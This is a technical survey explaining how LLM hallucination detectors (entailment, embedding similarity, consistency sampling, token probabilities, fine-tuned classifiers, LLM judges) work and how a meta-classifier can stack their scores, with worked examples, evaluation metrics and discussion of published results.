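# Combining Different Hallucination Detectors with a Meta-Classifier

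## What hallucination detectors do and what stacking means

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false or has no basis in the documents they are working from. Such text is called a hallucination. A hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely a piece of generated text is to be a hallucination. Different kinds of detector rely on different evidence and make partly different mistakes, which is the reason for combining them. Stacking combines them with a small second model, the meta-classifier, which takes the detectors' scores as input and outputs one final probability.

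### Unsupported text and false text

Suppose an LLM has this passage to work from:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for a world's fair in Paris. The engineer Gustave Eiffel's company built it in about two years.

It then generates three sentences about the tower.

| Generated sentence | Relation to the passage | True in the world? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work on the Eiffel Tower began in the 1880s. | Supported | Yes |
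| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. | Contradicted | No |
| The Eiffel Tower has three levels for visitors. | Absent | Yes |

The passage doesn't give a starting date, but a reader can infer that it was 1887, two years before 1889. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count paraphrases and inferences of this kind as supported. They define a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the input document. They would call the 1899 date an intrinsic hallucination, because it misstates material from the document, and the visitor levels an extrinsic one, because that material doesn't come from the document.

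Most detectors for this task ignore the difference. *FactCG* (2025), which presents a fact-checking model, defines a claim as grounded if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim that conflicts with the document, or that the reader cannot verify from it, is ungrounded, so the wrong date and the correct remark about visitor levels get the same label.

Faithfulness to a source and truth are separate properties. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is then unfaithful, though true, while repeating the error would be faithful. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether true additions do any harm, and favoured allowing background knowledge that improves a summary. *FaithBench* gives such additions a separate label,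 "benign". Anyone who trains a detector has to decide how to treat true additions first, because the choice determines what the labels mean.

The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers later used it for summaries and then for factual errors in general. The paper gives the example of a model whose prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who works on factual questions might not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose stating each time which reference "world" the text has to match, whether a document, a database, or the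 facts.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, and treats errors about the world as a separate problem of factuality. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because few people who run a detector can search the training data. Much of the work on combining detectors labels answers as right or wrong instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), for instance, defines hallucination as any nonfactual content. A working definition that fits most of the experiments is that generated text is a hallucination if its given source does not support it or,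 where there is no source, if it is factually wrong.

The two halves of that definition correspond to two tasks. Grounded checking compares a text with a given source. It suits summarization and retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and then answers from them. Closed-book checking has no source. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) uses the term for settings where the evidence is missing at the time of use. Reference answers may still exist offline, and researchers need them to label the training examples. The sentence about visitor levels is a hallucination in grounded checking but correct in closed-book checking, so a result from one task does not necessarily carry over to the other.

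### What the detectors measure

A base detector is a single model or score that rates how likely a text is to be unsupported. Four kinds matter most for checking text against a source. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither; here the source is the premise and the generated sentence is the hypothesis. Embedding similarity turns both texts into vectors and takes the cosine between them, on the assumption that unsupported text lies further from its source. A fine-tuned classifier is a text model trained on labelled examples to separate supported from unsupported text. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess whether the text is supported or correct. It can detect subtler errors than the simpler methods, but it can also hallucinate, as *HalluScan* (2026) points out.

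Any of these detectors can score a whole response, a sentence or a single claim. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of detectors, labels whole responses because smaller units are hard to define consistently across summaries, code and arithmetic. Chauhan and colleagues split long answers into claims and score each one.

Without a source, an NLI or embedding model has nothing obvious to compare the text with. Closed-book detectors therefore often use signals from the behaviour of the model that wrote the answer, and two of these are common.

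One is consistency. The detector puts the same prompt to the model several times, with some randomness in the output, and measures how far the answers agree. It can count exact matches, take embedding similarities, or use an NLI model to look for contradictions. In the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, as *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) describes it, the score is the share of sampled answers that contradict the main one. Semantic entropy uses NLI in another way. It puts answers that entail each other into one cluster, so that differences in wording do not count, and then computes

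SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in cluster C. If four of five answers date the tower's opening to 1889 and one to 1887, the entropy is 0.50. Five different dates would give 1.61, and full agreement gives zero.

The other signal is token probability. An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but that product shrinks as answers get longer. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore use the geometric mean,

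(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L),

for an answer of L tokens, and as a second score the smallest single probability. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the product is 0.16, the geometric mean 0.55 and the minimum 0.2. The minimum picks out the one doubtful token, which may well be the date or the name that matters.

A model computes token probabilities as it generates an answer, whereas consistency scores require extra generations. But many commercial interfaces do not expose the probabilities, so papers classify detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods need only text. Chauhan and colleagues call methods that need token probabilities white-box, while Li and colleagues call them gray-box and reserve "white-box" for methods that use a model's internal activations.

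Both signals measure the model's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model that has learned a wrong date may give it in every sample, and its semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be for a correct answer repeated in every sample. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) proposes two ways of adding token probabilities to help with this case. In the first, a rule uses semantic entropy when the samples form several clusters and switches to a classifier on token features when they form only one. In the second, which is a form of stacking, a single classifier receives both kinds of feature for every question and learns how to weigh them.

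### Combining scores

Stacking comes from *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992), which is about learning algorithms in general. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 2011) gives the plainest account of it. The first step is to collect every base model's output for each training example, along with the true label, using only outputs from models that were not trained on that example. The second step is to train an ordinary learning algorithm on this new data set. Wolpert called the original models level 0 and the model that learns from their outputs level 1. In hallucination detection, the level-1 model is the meta-classifier.

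A made-up case shows how this differs from simpler ways of combining scores. Suppose three detectors rate the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", with higher scores meaning more suspicion. The NLI model gives 0.9. The embedding score is only 0.1, since the sentence is so close to the passage in wording and topic, and a fine-tuned classifier gives 0.4. The plain average is 0.47, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the sentence passes. It also passes a majority vote, by two to one, and the vote throws away the information that the NLI score was far above the cut-off. Now take a logistic regression, a common choice of meta-classifier:

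P(hallucination) = σ(−2 + 4 × NLI + 0.5 × embedding + 1 × classifier).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here the sum is 2.05, which gives a probability of 0.89, so the meta-classifier flags the sentence. The weights in this example are invented. In practice, the meta-classifier learns them from labelled examples, and they can be wrong if the examples are few or unlike the texts it is later used on.

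Wolpert saw the simpler schemes as special cases of stacking. Picking the single best model is equivalent to using a level-1 model that uses only one input, and averaging is equivalent to using one that doesn't use the training labels. He called both "extraordinarily dumb" and expected better level-1 models to outperform them. The tuned weighted average of Bouchard and Chauhan falls between averaging and a full meta-classifier. It learns its weights from graded answers but requires them to be non-negative and add up to one. Logistic regression removes those constraints and adds a constant term. Decision trees can also learn conditional rules, such as relying on token probability only when the samples agree.

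Wolpert also thought that the level-0 models should be of all "types", and that a weak model is worth including only if it adds information that the others lack. One of his test problems was to work out how to pronounce the middle letter of a seven-letter window of text. Each of the three base models received only one letter, a different one for each model, and the level-1 model combined their outputs.

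Papers on hallucination use "stacking" for two rather different designs. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), which studies errors by the speech-recognition system Whisper, stacks two detectors that use different inputs. One is a set of boosted decision trees that uses features of the text, and the other is a recurrent neural network that uses Whisper's internal states. The meta-classifier takes their two probabilities and the length of the recording as input. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) instead trains boosted trees, random forests, a support vector machine, a neural network and a logistic regression on the same features, taken from an LLM's hidden states, and combines their outputs with another logistic regression. The medical system in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) likewise uses a logistic regression to combine three learning algorithms.

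Stacking several learners on one set of features can smooth out the quirks of each algorithm, but it can't add information that the features lack. If a hidden state looks the same for a true and a false answer, all five learners in *MultiHaluDet* will have trouble telling the answers apart. A gain from that design is therefore weak evidence that combining an NLI model with an LLM judge would work well. Chauhan and colleagues call their method "supervised ensembles", but it is stacking in the sense that matters here, because they train a classifier on the scores of many different detectors.

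### How to score a detector

Suppose a meta-classifier rates 100 texts, of which 20 are hallucinations, and for simplicity gives only three different probabilities.

| Stated probability of hallucination | Hallucinations | Supported texts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 44 | 45 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the 25 texts in the top row.

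- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are hallucinations: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of hallucinations that it flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of supported texts that it wrongly flags: 10 of 80, or 0.125.

All four depend on the threshold. At 0.2, the classifier would flag the top two rows, which would raise recall to 0.95 and the false positive rate to 0.45 but lower precision to 0.35.

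AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random hallucination gets a higher score than a random supported text, with ties counting half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The hallucination scores higher in 1,226 of them and ties in 298, so the AUROC is (1,226 + 149) / 1,600 = 0.86. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

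Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and it can be high even for a detector that ranks texts well. Of the texts with a stated probability of 0.9, only 60% are hallucinations, a gap of 0.30. The gaps in the other two rows are 0.17 and 0.08. Weighting each gap by the number of texts in its row gives an ECE of 0.16. Replacing the three stated probabilities with the observed frequencies (0.60, 0.13 and 0.02) would reduce the ECE to about zero without changing the AUROC, because the texts would stay in the same order.

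Published F1 scores need careful reading because papers differ on which class is positive. Li and colleagues treat hallucinations as positive, which is also the convention used above. Bouchard and Chauhan treat correct answers as positive, which would give the same 100 verdicts a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.90 instead of 0.67. Reversing both the labels and the direction of the score leaves AUROC unchanged. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on hallucinations and the recall on supported texts, is also the same under both conventions (0.81 in this example).

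## Entailment and embedding similarity scores

An NLI model takes one premise and one hypothesis at a time. A source and a generated answer usually have several sentences each, so a detector has to run the model many times and pool the results into one score.

### From sentence pairs to one score

The detector splits both texts into sentences, then runs the NLI model on every pair of a source sentence and a generated sentence to get an entailment probability for each pair. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four document sentences and three summary sentences, which makes 12 pairs.

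| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

One supporting passage is enough, so the detector keeps the highest value in each column. No document sentence supports summary sentence 3.

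The last step is to pool the three column values. The simpler version of SummaC takes their mean, 0.67. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, takes the minimum, so that the worst sentence decides:

score = 1 − min over sentences of max over passages of P(passage entails sentence).

For this summary, the score is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Using the mean instead would give only 0.33, so a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the unsupported sentence. *TRUE* (2022), which compares 12 consistency metrics on 11 datasets, identifies this as a weakness of metrics that average over parts of a text and suggests the minimum as a stricter alternative.

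Taking the minimum over sentences makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If the NLI model wrongly gives a low value to 5% of supported sentences, independently of each other, the detector flags 14% of fully supported three-sentence texts and 40% of ten-sentence ones. Taking the maximum over source passages can make the detector miss unsupported sentences, because a longer source is more likely to contain a passage that gets a high entailment value by accident.

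The trained version of SummaC uses all the entailment values for a summary sentence rather than relying on extremes. It sorts the values into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin from 10,000 synthetic examples. Its balanced accuracy averaged 74.4% over six datasets, against 72.1% for the max-then-mean version, though it did worse on one of them (64.7% against 70.4%). Laban and colleagues found that adding the contradiction probabilities changed the result by a point at most. Entailment alone suits grounded checking because contradicted and absent material both count as unsupported.

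*HalluScan* uses less computation. It has an LLM split the response into claims, runs the NLI model on each claim paired with only the most similar source passage, and averages the scores. If the similarity search picks the wrong passage, the entailment score will be wrong. An embedding score and an NLI score built this way can therefore both be wrong for the same response.

### Long documents and split evidence

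When Laban and colleagues gave the NLI model the whole document and the whole summary from the example above, it returned an entailment probability of 0.91. They attribute this score to a mismatch between training and use, since NLI datasets consist mostly of single sentences. Their test of different text units supports this explanation for only one of two models. The figures are balanced accuracies for the max-then-mean version.

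| Premise | Hypothesis | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole document | One sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two sentences | One sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

MNLI is a general NLI dataset. VitaminC pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, so a model trained on it has to detect small changes. Adding VitaminC to the training data helped as much as splitting the documents did, and with VitaminC included, splitting made almost no difference.

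*TRUE* supports the same conclusion. It trained an NLI model with 11 billion parameters and gave it each source whole. The model's average AUROC was 0.815, almost the same as SummaC's 0.814. Both did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens, but the large model still scored above 0.825 on the longest group, sources with more than 500 tokens.

Splitting also creates errors. For example, the claim "Work on the Eiffel Tower began in the 1880s" could be supported by two sentences, one saying that the tower opened in 1889 and the other that "it" took two years to build. Neither sentence entails the claim alone, so a sentence-by-sentence detector would probably flag it. A model that received both sentences would still have to work out what "it" refers to and subtract two from 1889. Overlapping or longer windows help only if the pieces of evidence are close together, and two-sentence windows gained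 less than a point in the SummaC tests.

Some false alarms come from text that makes no factual claim. In one dialogue example in *TRUE*, the speaker correctly reports that a therapy may help and adds that they are going to try it. Both NLI metrics marked this reply as inconsistent, probably because of the personal remark.

### Cosine similarity to the source

An embedding detector needs less work. Its encoder, the model that produces the vectors, runs only once per text, and the score is

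1 − max over passages of cos(answer, passage).

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The hallucination score rises as the cosine falls, so it is high for an answer about a different subject but usually not for one that differs from its source in one decisive word.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, gives an example from a program meant to catch changes of meaning in rewritten instructions. The original instruction said to withhold a study drug from participants who report chest tightness, and the rewrite said to administer it. The cosine was 0.9608, so the embedding score was 0.04, near its minimum. A working NLI model should give this pair an entailment probability near zero, and therefore a score near 1. The program raised an alarm only when the cosine fell below 0.60, and it caught none of 56 changes of meaning.

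Lowering the tolerance would not have solved the problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between a sentence saying that funding "may be available" and one saying that it "may very well be available". The similarity between one of these sentences and its negation is 0.98, so any cut-off that accepts the harmless rewording also accepts the negation.

Frias traces this to how people write. Reversing an instruction takes a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In Frias's examples, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements only 0.06. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same overlap, the two best of nine encoder set-ups reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. The samples were small, with ten pairs per condition, but the results suggest that the vectors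 do reflect reversals and that ordinary differences in wording obscure the effect.

*MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) reports a consistent result from a larger test, which used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, most often a changed number. Each sentence was paraphrased by machine translation into German and back. With an ordinary encoder, the paraphrase was closer to its own original than to the contradicting sentence in about 99% of 3,932 cases. Detection is harder because a detector must compare one answer's score with a fixed cut-off, without a matched alternative. In Frias's data, the best cut-off differed by a median of 0.26 between texts with high and low word overlap.

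Banerjee and Usbeck also argue that cosine cannot express contradiction, even in principle. Suppose a source gives a town 1,200 residents, a paraphrase agrees, and a third text says 1,400. If a high cosine meant contradiction, the first two texts would both have to be close to the third. They would then be close to each other, which would count as a contradiction although they agree. This is a good argument about searching for contradictions, but a hallucination detector needs a *low* cosine for the wrong number, and the geometry allows an encoder to place 1,400 far from 1,200. The obstacle is training, because the usual objective pulls texts together when they share vocabulary and topic, whether or not they are true, as Marín (2026) notes in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*.

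Embedding models are especially weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two candidate answers that differed only in the figure (20% or 5%). On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit integers, the format of most years, they performed at chance. These results probably overstate the problem for a detector that checks copied figures, because the task requires comparing sizes, which is harder than noticing that two dates differ.

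Similarity can still beat entailment when unsupported text differs widely from its source. *TRUE* includes BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens. On VitaminC, which contains small factual edits, BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.625 and the large NLI model had 0.883. On BEGIN, a set of dialogue replies, BERTScore had 0.879 and the NLI model had 0.826. Supported replies in BEGIN share many more words with their source than unsupported ones, and even a simple count of shared words reached 0.864.

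### Comparing sampled answers

Comparing an answer with its question works badly as a way to detect hallucinations when there is no source. Marín tried it on TruthfulQA, which pairs each of 817 questions with a true answer and a common misconception. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.365 and a small NLI model had 0.311, so both tended to score the misconception higher than the true answer. Consistency scores instead compare sampled answers with each other.

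The non-contradiction score applies an NLI model to the main answer and each of m samples:

1 − (1/m) × the sum of P(sample contradicts main answer).

Suppose the main answer says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, three samples agree, and one says 1887. If the contradiction probabilities are 0.02 for each agreeing sample and 0.95 for the other, their average is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. An embedding version would average the cosines between the main answer and the samples, and its score would probably stay close to 1 because the sentences differ in a single digit.

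Semantic entropy groups only answers that entail each other, which makes it sensitive to differences in detail. If four answers say "in 1889" and a fifth says "in the spring of 1889", the fifth entails the others but they do not entail it. Strict two-way clustering puts the fifth answer in its own cluster and gives an entropy of 0.50, the same as if it had said 1887. The added detail would barely change the non-contradiction score. A meta-classifier that receives both scores can therefore distinguish some harmless variation from real disagreement.

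"Semantic entropy" refers to more than one calculation. Chauhan and colleagues list one version that needs only the answers' text and another that also uses token probabilities, while Li and colleagues count it among the methods that need probabilities. Chauhan and colleagues also adapt the comparison to the task. For long answers, they build a graph that links claims to the sampled responses that entail them, and score each claim by how central it is in the graph. For code, where entailment between sentences has little meaning, an LLM judges whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input.

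Consistency scores can also be used for grounded checking, but the results vary widely. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT with three samples per question. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT was asked to write wrong answers, its F1 was 0.87. On RAGTruth, where people labelled the natural output of six models, its F1 was 0.34, with 0.94 recall and 0.21 precision. Those figures imply that about 18% of the RAGTruth answers were hallucinations and that the detector flagged roughly three quarters of the supported ones. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.31.

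The samples came from GPT-4-mini or, in a second run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the models that wrote the RAGTruth answers. The score therefore measured whether another model agreed with the answer, which may explain part of the poor result. On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, the GPT-4-mini version also did worse on longer sources, with F1 falling from 0.70 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.51 for those over 5,000.

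### "The Semantic Illusion"

Sinha's paper makes the strongest published case against embedding and NLI scores. It tests three scores and their average:

- an embedding score, 1 − max cosine;
- the NLI score with the minimum over sentences, as above;
- a token score, the share of content words in the answer with no similar word in the source.

The average gives each a weight of one third. Sinha sets the threshold with conformal prediction, which here means scoring a set of known hallucinations and placing the threshold so that about 5% of the scores fall below it. If new hallucinations come from the same distribution, the detector will catch about 95% of them. The guarantee does not cover supported texts, so the main measure of the detector is the share of those it wrongly flags.

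| Dataset | Where the hallucinations come from | Caught | Supported texts wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Natural output of six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

A swapped answer is easy to tell from a supported one because it belongs to another question. On HaluEval, the embedding and NLI scores each flagged every supported answer, as did a much larger embedding model from OpenAI, and the token score flagged 98%. When Sinha asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each HaluEval answer against its document, it wrongly flagged only 7%. Sinha concludes that reasoning can solve the task but that embeddings "cannot access" the signal.

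The 7% and 100% figures are not comparable, because the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that embeddings would wrongly flag about 78% at the same catch rate. The judge still does much better, but its 7% is more fairly compared with 78% than with 100%.

The experiment does not test stacking, because the weights were fixed in advance and the threshold was set using only hallucinations. No step could therefore learn how supported answers score. With a lower threshold target of 80%, the average caught 80.6% of HaluEval's hallucinations but wrongly flagged 90.2% of its supported answers, which is worse than flagging at random. About 19% of the hallucinations fell below the threshold, compared with only 10% of the supported answers. Very low scores, which should indicate good support, were therefore a mild sign of hallucination. A meta-classifier based on decision trees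 could learn this pattern from labelled examples of both kinds.

Other results on HaluEval also suggest that "cannot" is too strong. Marín used the cosine between question and answer, instead of document and answer, and separated HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.941. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that SelfCheckGPT caught 85% of the hallucinations while flagging only about 10% of the supported answers. Neither result shows that these methods work on natural errors, but the failure in Sinha's test evidently depends on which texts the detector compares and how.

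Sinha also claims that the direction of the score reverses between datasets because newer chatbots make more plausible errors, so that hallucinations score higher than supported texts on WikiBio but lower on HaluEval. The paper's own averages contradict this, since hallucinations score higher on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302). If there is a reversal on HaluEval, it is confined to the lowest scores. On RAGTruth, the false positive rates for older and newer model families were all between 86% and 89%, which doesn't suggest a trend either.

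The WikiBio figure is also uncertain because about 92% of the dataset's 238 texts contain hallucinations, leaving around 19 supported texts for measuring the false positive rate. RAGTruth's test set had 65 supported texts, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94.5%.

Reversed scores occur elsewhere. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.41 for three cosine scores on 5,000 held-out examples. A meta-classifier can give a reversed score a negative weight, but this only helps if the score is also reversed on new texts.

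### Newer entailment and embedding models

Many of the recent disappointing NLI results come from fairly small models. Sinha used BART-large, and Marín used a small version of DeBERTa. *TRUE* found in 2022 that replacing its NLI model with a smaller one lowered the average AUROC from 0.815 to 0.768. The recent results are therefore weak evidence of how well a large, current entailment model could perform.

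A larger model may still transfer poorly to new kinds of text. Frias tried replacing cosine similarity with an NLI model in the program that checked rewritten instructions. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the original examples but 0.533 on 40 separately written ones, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71. Part of the difficulty is that the program has to check whether two instructions are equivalent, while an NLI model tests whether one entails the other. If a rewrite drops one of two conditions, the original may still entail the rewrite. In grounded checking, the same omission would usually be acceptable.

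Work on embeddings has concentrated on small edits that change the meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) starts from 50,000 sentences and trains an encoder to place "I will go to school" nearer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school". Banerjee and Usbeck leave the ordinary embedding as it is and add a second set of vectors, divided into n "slots". For each slot, a text has a value v and a commitment a between 0 and 1, which indicates how far the text fills that slot. The "clash" between texts q and d is

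K(q, d) = (1/n) × Σ a_q a_d ‖v_q − v_d‖²,

summed over the slots. It is zero when the values match and large when both texts commit to different values. On the Wikipedia edits, a search score that added this clash to the cosine ranked the contradicting sentence above the paraphrase's original 40% of the time. An earlier method called SparseCL managed 12% and cosine alone 1%.

The learned values mostly encode which numbers appear in a sentence, regardless of their size. The model therefore rates "about 1,200" and "1,250" as contradictory as "1,200" and "9,000". That would cause false alarms on rounded figures, which are common in summaries. Banerjee and Usbeck tested the method on retrieval, not on hallucinations, but a meta-classifier could use the clash as a separate input alongside the cosine.

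They also found that training on synthetic contradictions can give misleading results. On older benchmarks, where GPT-4 had written the contradictions, their model kept 79% to 95% of its gain over cosine similarity even after they replaced each query's learned vector with an average one. The model had largely learned what GPT-4's contradictions look like. A detector trained on such data could score well without comparing an answer with its source.

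According to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), dense retrieval may generalize less well when the encoder is trained to be more sensitive to edits that swap subject and object, attach a modifier to the wrong noun, or flip a negation. This trade-off is serious for a search engine, which has to find relevant passages on any topic. It matters less for a detector, which can use one encoder to find the passage and another to score the answer against it.

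## Fine-tuned classifiers and LLM judges

Fine-tuned classifiers, unlike general NLI and embedding models, are trained on the kinds of error that a hallucination detector has to find. An LLM judge usually gets no such training and relies on its prompt and the abilities of a large general-purpose model.

### Training a classifier on the task

A classifier starts from a pretrained language model, often an encoder with 100 to 400 million parameters. It reads the source and the generated text as one sequence, so it can relate any word of the text to any word of the source. A final layer outputs a probability p that the text is unsupported. The training loss for one example is

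−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for an unsupported text and 0 for a supported one. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for an unsupported text and 2.30 for a supported one. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

A token-level classifier applies this loss to each token of the answer. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 307-million-parameter encoder this way. In "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", it should mark only the year. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter generative model to quote the unsupported words and name the type of error. The generative model did somewhat better, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.64, measured by the overlap between predicted and true spans.

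Human labels are expensive, so most training data is synthetic. FactCC (2020), an early detector, was trained on news sentences corrupted with fixed rules, such as swapping a name or adding a negation. Such rules are easy to apply, but language models make a wider range of errors. For TrueTeacher (2023), a large LLM therefore labelled summaries written by models. For MiniCheck (2024), GPT-4 wrote the unsupported examples. Vectara keeps most training details of its HHEM detector confidential, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) discloses that the open version 2.1 was trained on several datasets, including RAGTruth's human-labelled training set.

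Kovács and colleagues start from a correct answer and have an LLM propose a small replacement, such as changing 1889 to 1899. A program makes the edit, so the exact position of the error is known. The program discards edits that change too much, contain hints such as the word "incorrect", or add a supposedly invented name that appears in the source. About half of the proposed edits to code passed these checks.

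More data doesn't guarantee a better detector. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five classifiers on 12 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark for grounded checking. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinations and the F1 for supported texts.

| Classifier | Parameters | Training examples | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 |
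| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 |

GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they used as a judge, scored 86.1.

Model size explains little of FaithLens's lead over FactCG. When Si and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on FactCG's data, using only the labels, it scored 79.1, less than a point above FactCG. The remaining 7.3 points of the lead came from changes to the training. An LLM wrote reasoning and an explanation for each example, and a filter removed poor examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and explanations that led a weaker model to the right verdict.

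### What the training data teaches

Claims whose evidence lies in several places are hard for sentence-by-sentence NLI, but reading the whole source should help. HoVer, one of the 12 datasets, consists of such claims. FaithLens scored 82.9 on it and ClearCheck 80.3, while the other three scored between 73 and 75. FaithLens and ClearCheck write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas MiniCheck, which is about as large, does not. FactCG scored lowest even though it had trained on claims built to require several facts, so exposure to such claims was apparently less useful than learning to reason through them.

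Training also teaches a classifier what counts as support in a given kind of text. When a coding assistant fixes a bug, the correct answer usually contains lines that appear nowhere in the source. These lines count as supported if they follow from the user's request and use functions that exist. Kovács and colleagues tested several detectors on 2,015 coding answers, half of them with injected errors. MiniCheck caught every error with a precision of 0.50, so it must have flagged nearly every answer. HHEM caught 86% with the same precision, which is no better than guessing. An older detector that two of the same researchers had trained on ordinary documents reached a span F1 of 0.17, while the new 2-billion-parameter model reached 0.60. The new model had the advantage of training on errors injected by the same method, though in other repositories.

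Like Banerjee and Usbeck's embedding model, a classifier can learn the style of synthetic errors instead of how to check a source. Chen and colleagues trained one that reached an F1 of 0.996 on the ChatGPT-written errors in HaluEval but below 0.7 on natural errors. Classifiers can do better than that, since Kovács and colleagues' model reached 0.82 on RAGTruth. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set, but a nearly perfect score probably means that HaluEval's wrong answers have a recognisable style.

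A detector's performance can vary by task even when the errors are natural. On RAGTruth, *SIRIN* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.82 for fine-tuned encoders on question answering, but only 0.62 to 0.63 on summaries. A fine-tuned LLM with 4 billion parameters scored above 0.91 on all three of the dataset's tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini, used without task training, scored between 0.82 and 0.89. With enough labels from the target task, a small LLM can be a better detector than a larger general-purpose one.

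Test scores can also be too high when answers about the same source appear in both the training and test sets. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) points out that such answers share wording and evidence, so a classifier trained on some of them can recognise the rest. Kovács and colleagues avoid this by keeping all examples from one repository, paper or article in the same split.

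LLMs that help to prepare the training data also affect the classifier. Si and colleagues discarded every example on which their LLM disagreed with the existing label. *ThinknCheck* (2026) applied the same filter to the data for its 1-billion-parameter classifier, using GPT-4o-mini, which disagreed with about 21% of the labels. This filter removes wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled examples that the LLM gets wrong. Those are the cases in which a classifier could correct an LLM judge, so filtering may make the classifier less useful in a combination.

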